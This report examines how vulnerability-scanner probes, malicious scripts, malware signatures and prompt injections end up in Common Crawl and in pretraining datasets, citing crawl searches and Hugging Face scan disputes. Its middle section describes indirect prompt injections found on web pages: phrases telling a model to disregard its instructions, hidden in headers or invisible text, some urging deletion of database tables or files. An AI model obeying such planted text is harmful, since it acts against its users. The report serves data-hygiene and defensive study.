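# Exploit payloads and vulnerability-scanner residue in web crawls used for pretraining

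## How attack text gets onto web pages and into training data

Large language models learn mostly from text that crawlers copy from the public web, and some of that text is left over from attacks. Site owners, researchers and criminals all run automated tools that look for security holes by sending a website thousands of unusual inputs. Some of those inputs remain on the site in guestbooks, user profiles or error messages. Intruders also leave scripts and links on sites they break into, and security writers publish attack strings to explain them. Crawlers that later visit these pages copy the attack text along with the other content.

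A payload is the part of an attack that produces its intended effect, such as text meant to run as a database command. A probe is a string that a scanner sends to test whether a site mishandles input. Scanner residue is the probes and resulting error messages left on public pages after a scan.

Much of the crawled text comes through Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has published archives of the web since 2008. Common Crawl says its October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3.

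Nobody seems to have published a count of scanner probes in a pretraining corpus, the cleaned text on which a model first trains. Researchers have counted related material, such as database error messages, malware and flawed code. How well those counts can substitute for a count of probes depends on how each kind of material gets onto a page and what happens to it afterwards.

### What a scanner does

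NIST, the US standards institute, defines a web application scanner as a tool that crawls a site's pages, generates malicious inputs and evaluates the responses (*Web Application Scanners*, 2021). *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides the typical scanner into three modules. The crawler follows links to find every reachable page and every place that accepts input, such as form fields, URL parameters and file uploads. For each input, the attacker module generates values likely to trigger each type of flaw. The analysis module then examines the pages the site returns. If a test string produces a database error message, for example, the module may infer that the site is open to SQL injection.

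Many websites query their databases in SQL, and SQL injection works on sites that paste a visitor's input straight into a query. The master's thesis *Large-scale Security Analysis of HTTP Responses* (Carbol and Stegrell, 2023) gives the example of a page that looks up one user by number. A visitor who adds a condition that is always true to the number gets back every user's name and address.

Cross-site scripting puts an attacker's script into a page on a site that other people's browsers trust, so their browsers run it. In the reflected form, the site sends the script back in its response, as a search page does when it repeats the query. In the stored form, the site saves the script in its database, perhaps as a comment, and the script runs for everyone who opens the page. Path traversal is a simpler attack on sites that fetch files by name. The attacker supplies a path that leads out of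 the public folder to files the site's owner didn't mean to make public.

Stored cross-site scripting matters most here, because a scanner can hardly find it without leaving data on the site. *In depth security testing of Web applications* (McAllister, 2008) describes a scanner designed to create more lasting database entries for this reason. Current tools work the same way. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) includes an automatically generated test that saves an entry in a guestbook and then fetches the guestbook to check what it returns.

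### Routes onto the public web

The most detailed figures on how much scanners leave in comments and profiles are sixteen years old. Doupé and colleagues ran eleven scanners against WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site they had built with sixteen deliberate vulnerabilities. Given only the front page's address, five of the scanners registered user accounts, creating 127, 107, 74, 74 and 1 respectively. One scanner also posted 25 comments on pictures, all containing the same two filler words, which a search for attack strings would miss.

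Recognisable attack text appeared once a person had shown the scanners how to post a comment. One scanner left a disguised cross-site scripting payload, and another left a path traversal string. Some scanners submitted file names to the guestbook as tests, and when the guestbook displayed them, the scanners reported a leak of the server's file paths. Anyone who searches a crawl archive for signs of leaks can likewise mistake text submitted by a scanner for a real leak.

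This test used one site and long-obsolete tools, so it shows that scans can leave residue but gives no rate for the real web. Scanner makers acknowledge the problem. Acunetix's *Negative Impacts of Automated Vulnerability Scanners and How to Prevent them* warns that a scan can fill a comment section with garbage visible to every visitor, and advises customers to scan a private copy of the site. Doing so keeps the residue off the public site, but an attacker scanning someone else's site doesn't have that option.

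Error pages are a limited route for attack text to enter web crawls, although probes do trigger them. *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024) reports that 72% of studies of web API fuzzers (tools that send large amounts of generated input to a program's web interface) watch for status code 500, the general code for a server fault. But the server sends the error page to the scanner, so a crawler sees that page only if the crawler makes the same request, for example by following a link that contains the probe, or if a stored probe has broken the page for everyone.

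From 2013 until August 2016, Common Crawl kept no responses that lacked the success code, 200. Since then, it has stored them separately from its main archive. Nagel (2016), in *Data Sets Containing Robots.txt Files and Non-200 Responses*, explained that these pages are usually generated automatically and contain only standard phrases. An error message can still enter the main archive if an application prints it on a page that the server returns with code 200. Some applications do this, so Carbol and Stegrell could search crawl data for database errors as a hint of SQL injection flaws. These errors are only weak evidence of probing, since an ordinary programming fault can produce the same message.

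Server logs record the requests a scanner makes, and Acunetix notes that a scan can make them much larger. Logs that should be private are often publicly accessible. Yandex's *How easy is it?* describes a December 2007 search that found the log of a common file-transfer program on thousands of sites. A 2025 CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities), reproduced by Vulners, covers a WordPress plugin that left its log files open to anyone. Censys' *Dorking the Internet* reports 313,750 servers with open directory listings, containing about 477 million files of all kinds.

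However, two Common Crawl practices limit how much log text reaches training data. Common Crawl truncates long files, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since. It also extracts plain text only from HTML responses, according to *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024), so a bare log file would stay in the raw archive but not appear in the extracted text.

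Intruders also add their own material to sites. Carbol and Stegrell describe a site that accepts picture uploads without checking the file type. An attacker uploads a web shell instead of a picture, then opens it in a browser like any other page. A web shell is a script that lets an intruder control the server remotely. Other traces of a break-in include links to malware and tags that load a malicious script from elsewhere.

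Finally, people publish attack text on purpose, in tutorials, advisories, forum posts and exploit archives. Much of it starts as scan traffic. The owner of one personal website logged requests for nonexistent pages for about three years and turned the attacks among them into a public security guide, *The Attack Behind the 404s*. In *Web Searches For Archives*, Stevens (2025) published the names of backup files that scanners had been requesting from his server. Doupé and colleagues note that scanners also often take their test strings from published "cheat sheets", so the same string can appear in a textbook example, a scanner's code and a website's guestbook.

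### Four kinds of material

Because the strings overlap, counts of "malicious" or "vulnerable" pages can mix things that have little to do with each other. Four kinds need separating:

- Scanner residue, which a scan leaves by accident. It tends to be short and to have no connection with the page around it, like a fragment of a database query under a holiday photo.
- Live malicious content, which could do harm when the crawler copied it: an injected script, a web shell, a link to malware. A string or link suggesting that someone has already broken into the site is an indicator of compromise.
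- Quoted attack text, which an author displays in order to explain or discuss it.
- Vulnerable code, meaning ordinary code with a security flaw. Its author meant no harm, and it need not contain any attack string.

A model trains by predicting each piece of text from what comes before it, so the text around a string should matter about as much as the string itself. A tutorial presents a payload together with its purpose and often the fix, so a filter that deletes such pages also deletes security knowledge that defenders want. Scanner residue comes with no explanation, and because scanners send the same strings to many sites, a model might memorize them. A model trained on live malicious content might pass a harmful link or script on to a user. Vulnerable code might lead a model to write the same flaw into new programs, and a filter that looks for attack strings would miss that code.

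Those are expectations, and evidence for one doesn't support the others. Counting attack text is a more immediate problem. A plain text search cannot distinguish a probe in a guestbook from the same probe in a lecture, and a malware scanner that looks for signatures (fixed patterns typical of known malware) can flag a quoted sample. Counts of vulnerable pages are an even less direct measure. Carbol and Stegrell point out that a page can load a software library with a known flaw without using the flawed part, and such a page may never have been attacked.

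### From crawl archive to corpus

Common Crawl's *Get Started* describes the three main file types published for each crawl. WARC files store the raw request, the response headers and the full HTML for each page. WAT files store metadata computed from the WARC files, including headers, page titles and links. WET files store plain text. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.78 TiB of compressed WARC files for that month, 13.92 TiB of WAT and 5.84 TiB of WET, so the text takes up about 7% as much space as the raw archive. Responses without a success code take up another 2.63 TiB.

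Hardly anyone screens the content at this stage. Common Crawl removes mainly spam, because, as its director told Baack, other pages might be useful to someone downstream. However, it takes more pages from domains that many others link to, which probably favours well-known security forums over forgotten guestbooks, and so favours quoted attack text over scanner residue.

A scanner might post a cross-site scripting probe, a small script between HTML script tags, as a comment on a photo site. If the site rewrites the special characters, browsers display the comment as text, so the probe ends up in the WET file. If the site is vulnerable and leaves the tags unchanged, the browser runs the script and displays nothing, and text extraction should remove the script with the rest of the HTML code. This type of probe therefore reaches the WET file mainly from sites where the attack failed. Most SQL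 injection and path traversal probes contain no tags, so they end up in the file either way.

On a second hypothetical page, a probe makes a database query fail. For debugging, the programmer has the site write the failed query into an HTML comment, which is part of the page's source but isn't displayed by browsers. The WARC file includes this comment because it keeps the page's source. The comment should be missing from the WET file, which Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes as body text without any HTML code. The document doesn't mention HTML comments, but they are part of that code. Only someone who uses the WARC files and keeps the raw HTML would train on this probe.

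| Where the string sits | WARC | WAT | WET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible comment, displayed as text | yes | no | yes |
| Visible comment field, but run as a script | yes | no | no |
| HTML comment | yes | no | no |
| Address of a script loaded from another site | yes | yes | no |
| Error page with status 500 | separate file | no | no |

Prompt injection is text that someone puts on a page to make a language model follow instructions its user did not give. Placement matters in the same way here, because most of the known cases sit in parts of a page that browsers do not display. But text hidden only through styling is still ordinary text in the HTML, and an extractor that ignores styling may well keep it.

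A cleaning pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns an archive into a corpus, starts from either the WET files or text freshly extracted from the WARC files. Baack reports that the research group EleutherAI used the WARC files for its corpus Pile-CC because the WET text included clutter such as menu item names. A stricter extractor like this can remove the photo site's entire comment section, including the visible probe.

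If the probe gets past extraction, it goes through filters that Baack sorts into four approaches, none of which targets attack text. Language detection usually scores the page as a whole, so one strange comment on an English page makes little difference. The simple quality rules that follow differ between pipelines. A rule that keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark keeps or deletes a probe depending on its last character, while a list of forbidden words can remove the entire page because of a word unrelated to the probe.

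Many pipelines next use classifiers that score a page by how closely it resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia. A well-written tutorial on SQL injection is more likely to pass than a neglected guestbook. The last step is to remove duplicates. If a scanner has posted the same string on a thousand photo sites, a pipeline that compares only whole documents will keep all thousand pages because they differ elsewhere. A pipeline that also compares passages can remove the repeated string if it is long enough to count as a passage.

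## Searches for attack traces in raw crawl archives

Attack text has to be in the crawl archive before it can end up in a pretraining corpus, so the archive is a natural place to start counting. For their thesis, Carbol and Stegrell searched about 3.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's January/February 2023 archive for 42 indicators, including database error messages, phrases from web shells, addresses of malicious scripts and, above all, version numbers of software with known flaws. They were looking for vulnerable websites, not studying language models, and the crawl is now almost four years old. But their thesis is a reasonable baseline because they counted pages with several kinds of attack trace across a whole archive.

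In their thesis, Carbol and Stegrell found indicators on 273 million pages, about 8.5% of the crawl. That total doesn't help measure attack text, because nearly all of those pages merely came from sites with outdated software, and a software version number isn't attack text. On 141 million pages, the indicator was an old version number for Apache, a common web server program. 87 million pages loaded an old release of jQuery UI, a library of interface elements such as buttons and menus. Some pages probably count in both groups.

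### Error messages, web shells and an injected script

Carbol and Stegrell searched the WET files, which contain the text extracted from pages rather than their full source. They found general SQL error messages on 108,004 pages across 8,290 domains. Messages specific to Microsoft's database software appeared on 1,602 pages, and messages specific to the PostgreSQL database appeared on 971.

Syntax error messages from the MySQL database could help separate errors caused by probes from ordinary programming faults, because they quote the part of the query near the error. If a probe broke the query, the message will often include some of the probe. Carbol and Stegrell only counted pages, but someone could rerun the search and check what each message quotes.

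Five of the other indicators were phrases typical of particular web shells. One matched 57 pages, three matched 9, 6 and 2, and the fifth matched none, for a total of 74. A crawler mostly reaches pages that other pages link to, and an intruder has little reason to link to a web shell, so the total is a poor guide to how many servers have one. It is better evidence that these five phrases are nearly absent from crawled text. Carbol and Stegrell also searched for an error text that hints at remote code execution, an attack in which outsiders run their own commands on the server, and found it on 70 pages.

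The largest count of live malicious content came from a single campaign. The source of 316,354 pages across 4,936 domains loaded a script from an address belonging to that campaign. That is about 64 pages per domain, probably because the intruders had changed a template shared by many pages on a site. The total is almost three times the count for SQL errors, even though it covers only one campaign. However, a corpus built from the WET files would contain none of these traces, because the indicator is the address of an external script.

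Carbol and Stegrell also counted 2.8 million pages on 94,308 domains with titles typical of an open directory listing. Some of these listings may lead to server logs, but the search covered only the page titles, not the listed files. They note that site owners often mean these files to be public.

### How many matches are quotations

Carbol and Stegrell found that many of the pages matched by their text searches were discussions. Many of the SQL matches were forum threads, FAQs and help pages about fixing SQL errors. Some matches for the remote code execution text came from security forums where people were explaining that text as a warning sign. The thesis gives no false positive rate, but Carbol and Stegrell considered the problem serious enough to exclude SQL errors, text keywords and directory listings from their analysis of the million most visited sites.

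One indicator was an email program whose presence suggests a break-in. A text search for the program's name also matched unrelated pages, so the researchers searched instead for a script tag that it adds to the page source. The final count was 225 pages on nine domains. This probably works because people who write about an attack display its code as text and seldom build it into their own pages. The method finds only traces that include distinctive source code, which a probe in a guestbook usually lacks.

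A forum thread about SQL errors is a false positive in a search for vulnerable websites, but a study of pretraining data should count it in a separate category for quoted attack text. The thesis does not give separate counts for vulnerable websites and pages that only discuss such errors.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for prompt injections in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They compiled 3,963 typical phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and searched the raw WARC files for them. They found 27,860 candidates on 20,350 pages and 999 hosts. After validation, 12,075 remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

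Khodayari and colleagues validated the matches using rules and manual review. They accepted every match in an HTTP header (the technical information that a server sends ahead of the page) without further review, because they saw no ordinary reason for such a phrase to be there. They grouped the remaining matches by phrase, surrounding text and position on the page. They used a random sample of 1,000 groups to identify common harmless cases, such as tutorials and code examples, and labelled other matches in similar surroundings as harmless too. When a match was still unclear, they opened representative pages in a browser or judged the case individually. The test was whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only described or quoted one.

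This is far more checking than the SQL errors received, but it has weak points. The reviewers never assessed the matches in headers, which make up 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed cases (45%). Counting these as confirmed seems sound, since hardly anyone would publish a tutorial in a header. The group labels are a bigger worry, because one wrong label can misclassify many matches. The search also misses injections that are disguised, in other languages, or worded in a new way, so the authors describe their result as a lower bound.

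The reviewers confirmed no injections on 10,674 pages, slightly more than half of those with any match. The overall share of real injections is higher than the share in page content because every header match counted as confirmed. Outside the headers, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 6,667 of 22,452 candidates. The other 70% or so were quotations, explanations or something else harmless.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes the same difficulty. Google's researchers also searched Common Crawl for typical phrases, and most of the early matches came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. They then used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage as part of the document's narrative or seemingly out of place, and people reviewed the results. A similar check might work for scanner residue. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between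 November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no absolute counts.

Common Crawl has searched for prompt injections in llms.txt files, which are short guides to websites written for language models. It requested these files from a large random sample of sites for its July 2026 crawl, along with some sites already known to have them. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers the 584,107 non-empty files it received. Ten of these matched the strictest test for instructions aimed at the model itself, according to Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*. Four were genuine, all planted by people who wanted to make a point. The other six were false positives, mostly documentation that quoted control tokens (special markers in a model's input) to explain them.

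The four genuine cases amount to about 7 per million files, close to the rate in Khodayari and colleagues' search. Four cases are too few for the similarity to mean much, and llms.txt files are unlike ordinary pages. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* estimates that software generated 68% of them from templates. Because they are not HTML, they should also be missing from the WET files.

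The share of quotations could easily be higher among the SQL errors than the 70% for prompt injection, because programmers often ask for help with SQL errors, while prompt injection is a much newer and narrower topic. Applying the 70% to the 108,004 pages with SQL errors would give about 32,000 that show a real error, which could easily be too many.

### Who puts the text there, and where on the page

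Most of the confirmed prompt injections are copies of a few texts. Khodayari and colleagues supplemented their Common Crawl results with matches from Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. They then grouped prompts whose wording largely overlapped, treating numbers and random strings as interchangeable. This produced 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the cases. The most frequent, an instruction to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages on only two hosts, so one site owner's decision can add hundreds of pages to the count.

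In the same study's Common Crawl data, site operators were responsible for about 81% of the prompt injections. Another 18% were in material that customers had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections, on 127 pages, came from comments, forum posts and similar contributions by users, which is about 0.1 pages per million. Scanners also leave probes in user-contributed content such as guestbooks, so hardly any of the prompt injections arrived the way scanner residue does. This rate can't be used to estimate how common probes are, because scanners fill in forms automatically and in bulk, while a person usually types a prompt injection into a comment on purpose.

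These prompts overlap slightly with older kinds of attack text. Across all three sources, 157 of them contain an instruction for the model to run or repeat a command, such as one that would delete database tables or files. A plain search for SQL injection payloads could match some of these, and a person would have to decide which kind of attack each match is.

About 70% of the confirmed injections are in parts of a response that browsers never display, such as headers, comments in the page source, and data meant for search engines. Others are in ordinary page elements, but the site hides them with tiny type, text in the background colour or similar tricks. In total, 87% are invisible to visitors.

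Only the second of these two forms of hiding is likely to get text into the WET files. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in ordinary page elements on roughly 3,300 pages across all three sources. Even if all of those pages came from Common Crawl, they would make up fewer than 3 pages per million, compared with 8 per million for all confirmed injections in the raw archive. Extraction alone would therefore remove most of the affected pages before any quality filter runs.

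### How long the material stays online

Carbol and Stegrell revisited 1,000 of the pages with the malicious script in late April 2023, about three months after the crawl. The script was gone from 404 (76%) of the 532 pages they could still reach. Outdated software was more likely to remain. Of the reachable pages that had an old jQuery UI, 71% still used a vulnerable version.

Prompt injections also last longer than the malicious script did, which makes sense if the site's own operator put them there. Khodayari and colleagues revisited the injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026, three months after the crawl, and found that 34% had disappeared. They also looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

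Removing a malicious script from a website doesn't remove it from earlier crawls. All 404 cleaned pages still load the script in their early 2023 copies, so training data taken from that archive's raw HTML would include the script's address. In a corpus that combines several crawls, an injection that stays online for a year can appear once per crawl unless the cleaning pipeline recognises the copies as duplicates, while one removed within weeks may appear in only one crawl.

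### What testing every match adds

A pattern match shows only that a string has the right form, but some kinds of string can be checked further. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, searches training data for passwords and API keys (strings that give a program access to an online service). It tries each candidate on the service that issued it and counts only those that work. The method is instructive, although the counts don't indicate how much exploit text the data contains, since credentials aren't exploit text.

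In *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive of 2.67 billion pages. He found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about 1,030 pages per million. Web developers had copied many of the credentials from page to page, and a single key appeared 57,029 times. Far more strings looked like credentials but didn't work when tested, though Leon doesn't say how many. The title is misleading because Leon scanned the raw archive, and it is unknown what the Chinese company DeepSeek kept of it for training.

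Two scans from 2026 looked at data closer to what developers train on. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) searched the public datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers The Stack v3, a collection of public code assembled for training. The 543,699 credentials still worked in July 2026, eleven months after the code crawl ended. The company has an interest in reporting large numbers, but counting only credentials that log in successfully leaves less room for exaggeration than counting strings that look like credentials.

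Carbol and Stegrell tested some of their vulnerable sites with harmless attacks, such as making a message pop up in their own browser. For one flaw in a WordPress theme, the attack worked on 1,018 of the 4,231 pages that still showed signs of the flaw, or 24%. For a flaw in the forum software vBulletin, it worked on 9 of 107 domains. An attack on a vulnerable version of Apache failed on all 255 domains that still showed that version number. They note that some of the failures may be due to firewalls or faults in the test scripts. Even so, a count based on version numbers alone would have overstated the number of sites open to these attacks by a factor of four or more.

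There is no comparable test for scanner residue. Running a probe against a test site shows what it does, but not whether a scanner or a textbook author put the string on the page. Crawl archives don't record how a string got onto a page, so the surrounding text is the best available evidence. Any count of residue will therefore need the kind of review that Khodayari and colleagues carried out.

### Pages per million

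Dividing each count by the number of pages searched puts the results on a common scale. The table also gives the number of affected sites, because a few large sites can dominate a count of pages. A site is a domain in Carbol and Stegrell's rows and a host in Khodayari and colleagues' row. Carbol and Stegrell's crawl contained about 33 million domains.

| Material | Source | Pages | Pages per million | Sites | Sites per million |
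|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One malicious-script campaign | Carbol and Stegrell | 316,354 | 99 | 4,936 | 150 |
| General SQL error messages | Carbol and Stegrell | 108,004 | 34 | 8,290 | 250 |
| Confirmed prompt injections | Khodayari and colleagues | 9,676 | 8 | 285 | 11 |
| Five web-shell phrases | Carbol and Stegrell | 74 | 0.02 | at most 48 | 1.5 |

Even these small rates amount to many pages in a very large archive. If SQL error messages are as common now as they were in 2023, Common Crawl's October 2026 archive of 2.16 billion pages contains about 73,000 pages with one.

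Adding up the rows would give a meaningless total because the counts come from crawls almost three years apart and from different parts of the archive. The SQL errors and web-shell phrases come from the extracted text, the malicious script from the metadata, and the prompt injections from the raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues removed quotations, while the SQL figure still includes them. The counts also depend on the choice of indicators. Carbol and Stegrell picked theirs to try out different ways of detecting problems, and a sixth web-shell phrase or a second campaign might have changed those rows considerably.

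The ranking depends on whether one counts pages or sites. SQL errors affect about four times as many pages per million as prompt injections do, but more than twenty times as many sites. The malicious script ranks first by pages and second by sites. The page count is more relevant to training because a model is trained on text, regardless of how many sites it comes from. But when the pages are near-copies from one site, duplicate removal may delete most of them.

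No row in the table gives a rate of scanner residue, or an upper or lower limit for one. The SQL row comes closest, but it includes forum threads and ordinary programming faults, which have nothing to do with scanners. It also omits every probe that a site stored without an error, such as those saved in a guestbook, and no other row counts them.

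## Malware scans and documentation of released datasets

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware, which amounts to a rough search for attack text in many of the corpora that developers share there. These corpora are closer to what a model trains on than the raw archive that Carbol and Stegrell searched. But the scanner is meant to protect computers from infected files, and text ranging from exploit code to the title of a short story can trigger a warning on a dataset's page.

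### How one sentence flags a whole file

Hugging Face runs ClamAV, a free malware scanner, each time an owner changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. If the scanner flags any file, visitors see a warning. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove flagged files, after which the repository counts as safe again.

ClamAV's *Extended signature format* describes a basic format in which a signature consists of a name, a target file type, a position in the file and a sequence of bytes. Theposition and the file type can each be "any", although ClamAV considers signatures that target any file type less than ideal. The bytes may spell out an ordinary sentence, such as a message that a virus displays on the screen. Such a message makes a good signature when scanning programs, because hardly any other program contains it, but in crawled text it can come from anyone who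 wrote about the virus.

Publishers split a large corpus into shards, files that can each hold hundreds of thousands of documents, and ClamAV reports one result per shard. If one document in a million contained a sentence that matches a ClamAV signature, and each shard held 300,000 documents, ClamAV would flag about 26% of the shards. Splitting each shard into ten would lower the share to 3% without changing the text. A count of flagged shards is therefore a poor measure of the number of matching documents unless the reader also knows the shard size.

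### What the matching documents were

In *Unsafe Files*, GetzPro asked why Hugging Face had marked parts of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, as unsafe. A Hugging Face employee rescanned two of the shards in May 2023. ClamAV compared the first, 1.34 GB of text once unpacked, with about 8.7 million signatures. The only match was a single sentence, the warning not to switch off the computer that the 1989 virus Disk Killer displays on screen. The employee concluded that the shard might well contain the source code of a virus.

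One of OSCAR's maintainers then looked up the document and found a Polish article about viruses. It quoted the attack message and described how an inexperienced user would fall for it. In the second shard, the signature was a sentence from a scam email, a threat to have the mayor close the recipient's bank account. The document was a comedy blog post that reproduced scammers' emails, which are fraud but have nothing to do with software flaws.

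Another signature is the title of Fritz Leiber's science fiction story *Kreativity For Kats*. In the thread *One of my datasets was marked unsafe*, the owner of a collection of Project Gutenberg books traced a trojan warning to this story, then removed the story and re-uploaded the rest. The same signature flagged shards of another dataset, OmniCorpus-CC, according to *One parquet file of my dataset was marked unsafe*.

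A flag on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2, is harder to dismiss. afmck, in *file marked as unsafe*, reported it as a likely false positive. The signature is for an exploit of a 2017 CVE and requires two matches. One is a script block that addresses Microsoft Outlook and Windows scripting tools, and the other is a software component's identification code. Hardly anyone would write both by chance.

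Text extraction normally removes scripts, so the code probably came from a page that displayed it to readers, such as a security write-up. Alternatively, the signature may have matched pieces of text from different pages, because it allows any amount of text between its pieces and a shard joins thousands of unrelated documents. Nobody in the thread looked up the document. One participant remarked that raw text on this scale definitely contains some viruses and exploits.

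A malware scan also flagged the training data of CodeParrot, a small model that writes code. In *Trojan in common_voice dataset?*, Enrico gave the signature's name, which refers to shellcode, the machine instructions that an exploit runs on its target. He pointed out that the files only store text and apparently can't be executed. That should reassure people who download the data, but a model trains on the text whether or not a computer could run it.

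These are a few cases that someone chose to investigate, so they can't provide a false positive rate. They do suggest that matches in general web text are often quotations, as many matches in the crawl searches were.

### Why the counts of flagged files disagree

| Dataset | Flagged files |
|---|---|
| C4, all versions | 749 |
| C4, one user's copy | 3 |
| FineWeb, one user's deduplicated copy | 218 |
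| Zyda-2 | 42 |
| CulturaX | 3 |

C4 is a corpus made from a single Common Crawl archive. The figure of 749 flagged files comes from cwallenwein's *Are the unsafe files from C4 also in RedPajama?*, and the copy with only three is lsb's *c4*. Nobody has explained the difference, but there are two likely reasons. Ai2's *c4*, the main repository, is larger, with 10 to 100 billion rows according to Hugging Face, compared with at most one billion for the copy. It holds five versions of the corpus, including a multilingual one and an English one without the usual cleaning. An English document that triggers the scanner can also appear in several of these versions, causing a shard to be flagged in each.

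The second reason is the file format. ClamAV unpacked OSCAR's compressed shards before searching them. The small copy of C4 uses parquet, a table format that often compresses its contents internally, and a scanner that doesn't undo this compression may miss a string. Two users who rescanned flagged parquet files on their own computers found nothing. But the logs they posted in the OmniCorpus-CC thread and in *HF virus reporting false positives?* show that ClamAV read 470 MB in one case and 283 MB in the other, and scanned 0 MB in both. The users hadn't raised ClamAV's size limits, as the employee who rescanned OSCAR had done (to 4,000 MB), so ClamAV probably skipped their files and reported them as clean.

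According to a reply in *Three of the dataset files have been flagged as harmful*, CulturaX is a cleaned version of OSCAR, so it inherited the problem but has fewer flagged files. Cleaning may well have removed some of the matching documents, but CulturaX also uses parquet, so the lower count doesn't prove that it did.

The 218 files belong to a copy of FineWeb, a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Common Crawl's 2013 to 2024 archives. A user was uploading a version with duplicate rows removed and nothing added, but the platform flagged the copy and not the original. Someone replied in *Exact copy of this dataset on HuggingFace* that the flags were false positives and that Hugging Face, which makes FineWeb, had exempted the original from the scan. As far as they knew, only the company's own repositories could get this exemption.

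Calling the flags false positives is reasonable if the question is whether FineWeb could infect a computer. But the reply gives no signatures or documents, so it's unclear how many of the 218 shards contain real exploit code as text. The original has no warning only because of the exemption. Hugging Face lists 42 unsafe files for Zyda-2, another large web corpus, also without saying what matched. In *dataset flagged with unsafe code (viruses)?*, johnrobinsn (2023) asked about virus warnings on a deduplicated version of EleutherAI's corpus The Pile, but no one has replied.

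RedPajama, an open corpus for training language models, includes C4's main English version, and its makers confirmed to cwallenwein that they had kept all of it, including the flagged shards. This was probably the right decision, because deleting a shard over one match would discard a huge number of harmless documents.

### The argument over the warnings

Participants in GetzPro's thread disagreed about whether Hugging Face should keep scanning such datasets. An OSCAR maintainer listed points on both sides. The maintainer said that the files can't do any damage as they are, and that the few flagged articles they had read were of good quality. If users filter out flagged content, they may remove good writing about security from the corpus without noticing. The maintainer also said that hundreds of warnings on one dataset look like a software bug, so people stop paying attention to them. Another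 participant said they had already stopped.

The maintainer argued for the warnings on the grounds that a model trained on harmful code might reproduce it, and somebody might then run the output. OSCAR already labels documents that may be harmful in other ways, so a malware label would fit with the existing ones. But the label would have to apply to individual documents, and the scanner only labels shards.

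One user proposed that the platform show the matching record and let the dataset's owner dismiss the warning. The user saw little risk in this, since a malicious owner could do worse things to the data. The Hugging Face employee objected that a check is pointless if owners can dismiss their own warnings. Another OSCAR maintainer liked having an outside check, because the corpus is too big to inspect by hand, but wanted a way to clear a file after someone had read the flagged passage.

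Keeping the scans is justified if they occasionally find a real exploit, as may have happened with OpenWebText. However, most of the objections are to the form of the warning, which names the shard but not the document. If the platform named both, maintainers could read a few hundred passages, label the quotations and delete the rest. This review would also give researchers the missing false positive rate.

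Hugging Face has since added more scanning, mainly to protect people who download files. Cisco, whose security division develops ClamAV, now scans all public files on the platform with an updated version that also detects malicious code in AI models, since some model formats can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loads them. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its own scan results would also appear on the platform, for both datasets and models. Neither announcement mentions locating the matching document within a shard of text.

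### Removing malware from code collections

In a collection of source code, each program is usually a separate file, so a match identifies a file that a person can read or delete. A match is also more likely to be actual malware, since public code repositories do contain malware, whether for research, for use or by accident.

*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes a code-writing model and its training data, which came from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed GitHub code. Hugging Face's scanner had marked 654 files in The Stack as unsafe, and volunteers helped remove them before the release of version 1.2. The final training data had about 306 million entries, so if the 654 were individual source files, they would amount to roughly two per million.

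Li and colleagues warn that the scanner may have missed some malicious code in The Stack, and that StarCoder might be able to write malware, a use its licence forbids. The project's legal and ethics group also decided not to publish the malicious code it had identified, although it recognised that the code might be useful to security researchers. The decision is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how many of the files were real malware.

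In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report scanning the dataset themselves, using ClamAV 1.2 with additional signatures from SaneSecurity, an unofficial supplier. They left out signatures that SaneSecurity rated as likely to cause false positives. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

This rate is about 45 times the rough figure for the first version, but the increase seems to be due more to the choice of signatures than to any change in the code on GitHub. From their names, the ten most frequent signatures all appear to come from the unofficial sets, so the standard scan on Hugging Face would probably have missed many of these files.

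The most frequent signature, with 11,876 matches, is for malicious scripts in Visual Basic, a Microsoft language. The second, with 2,251 matches, has a name that refers to JavaScript exploits on compromised websites, which would make it an indicator of compromise. Five signatures for suspicious JavaScript account for another 6,681 matches. Two of the top ten signatures are for spam, with 2,389 matches in total, so some of the text flagged as malware in this code collection only resembles junk mail.

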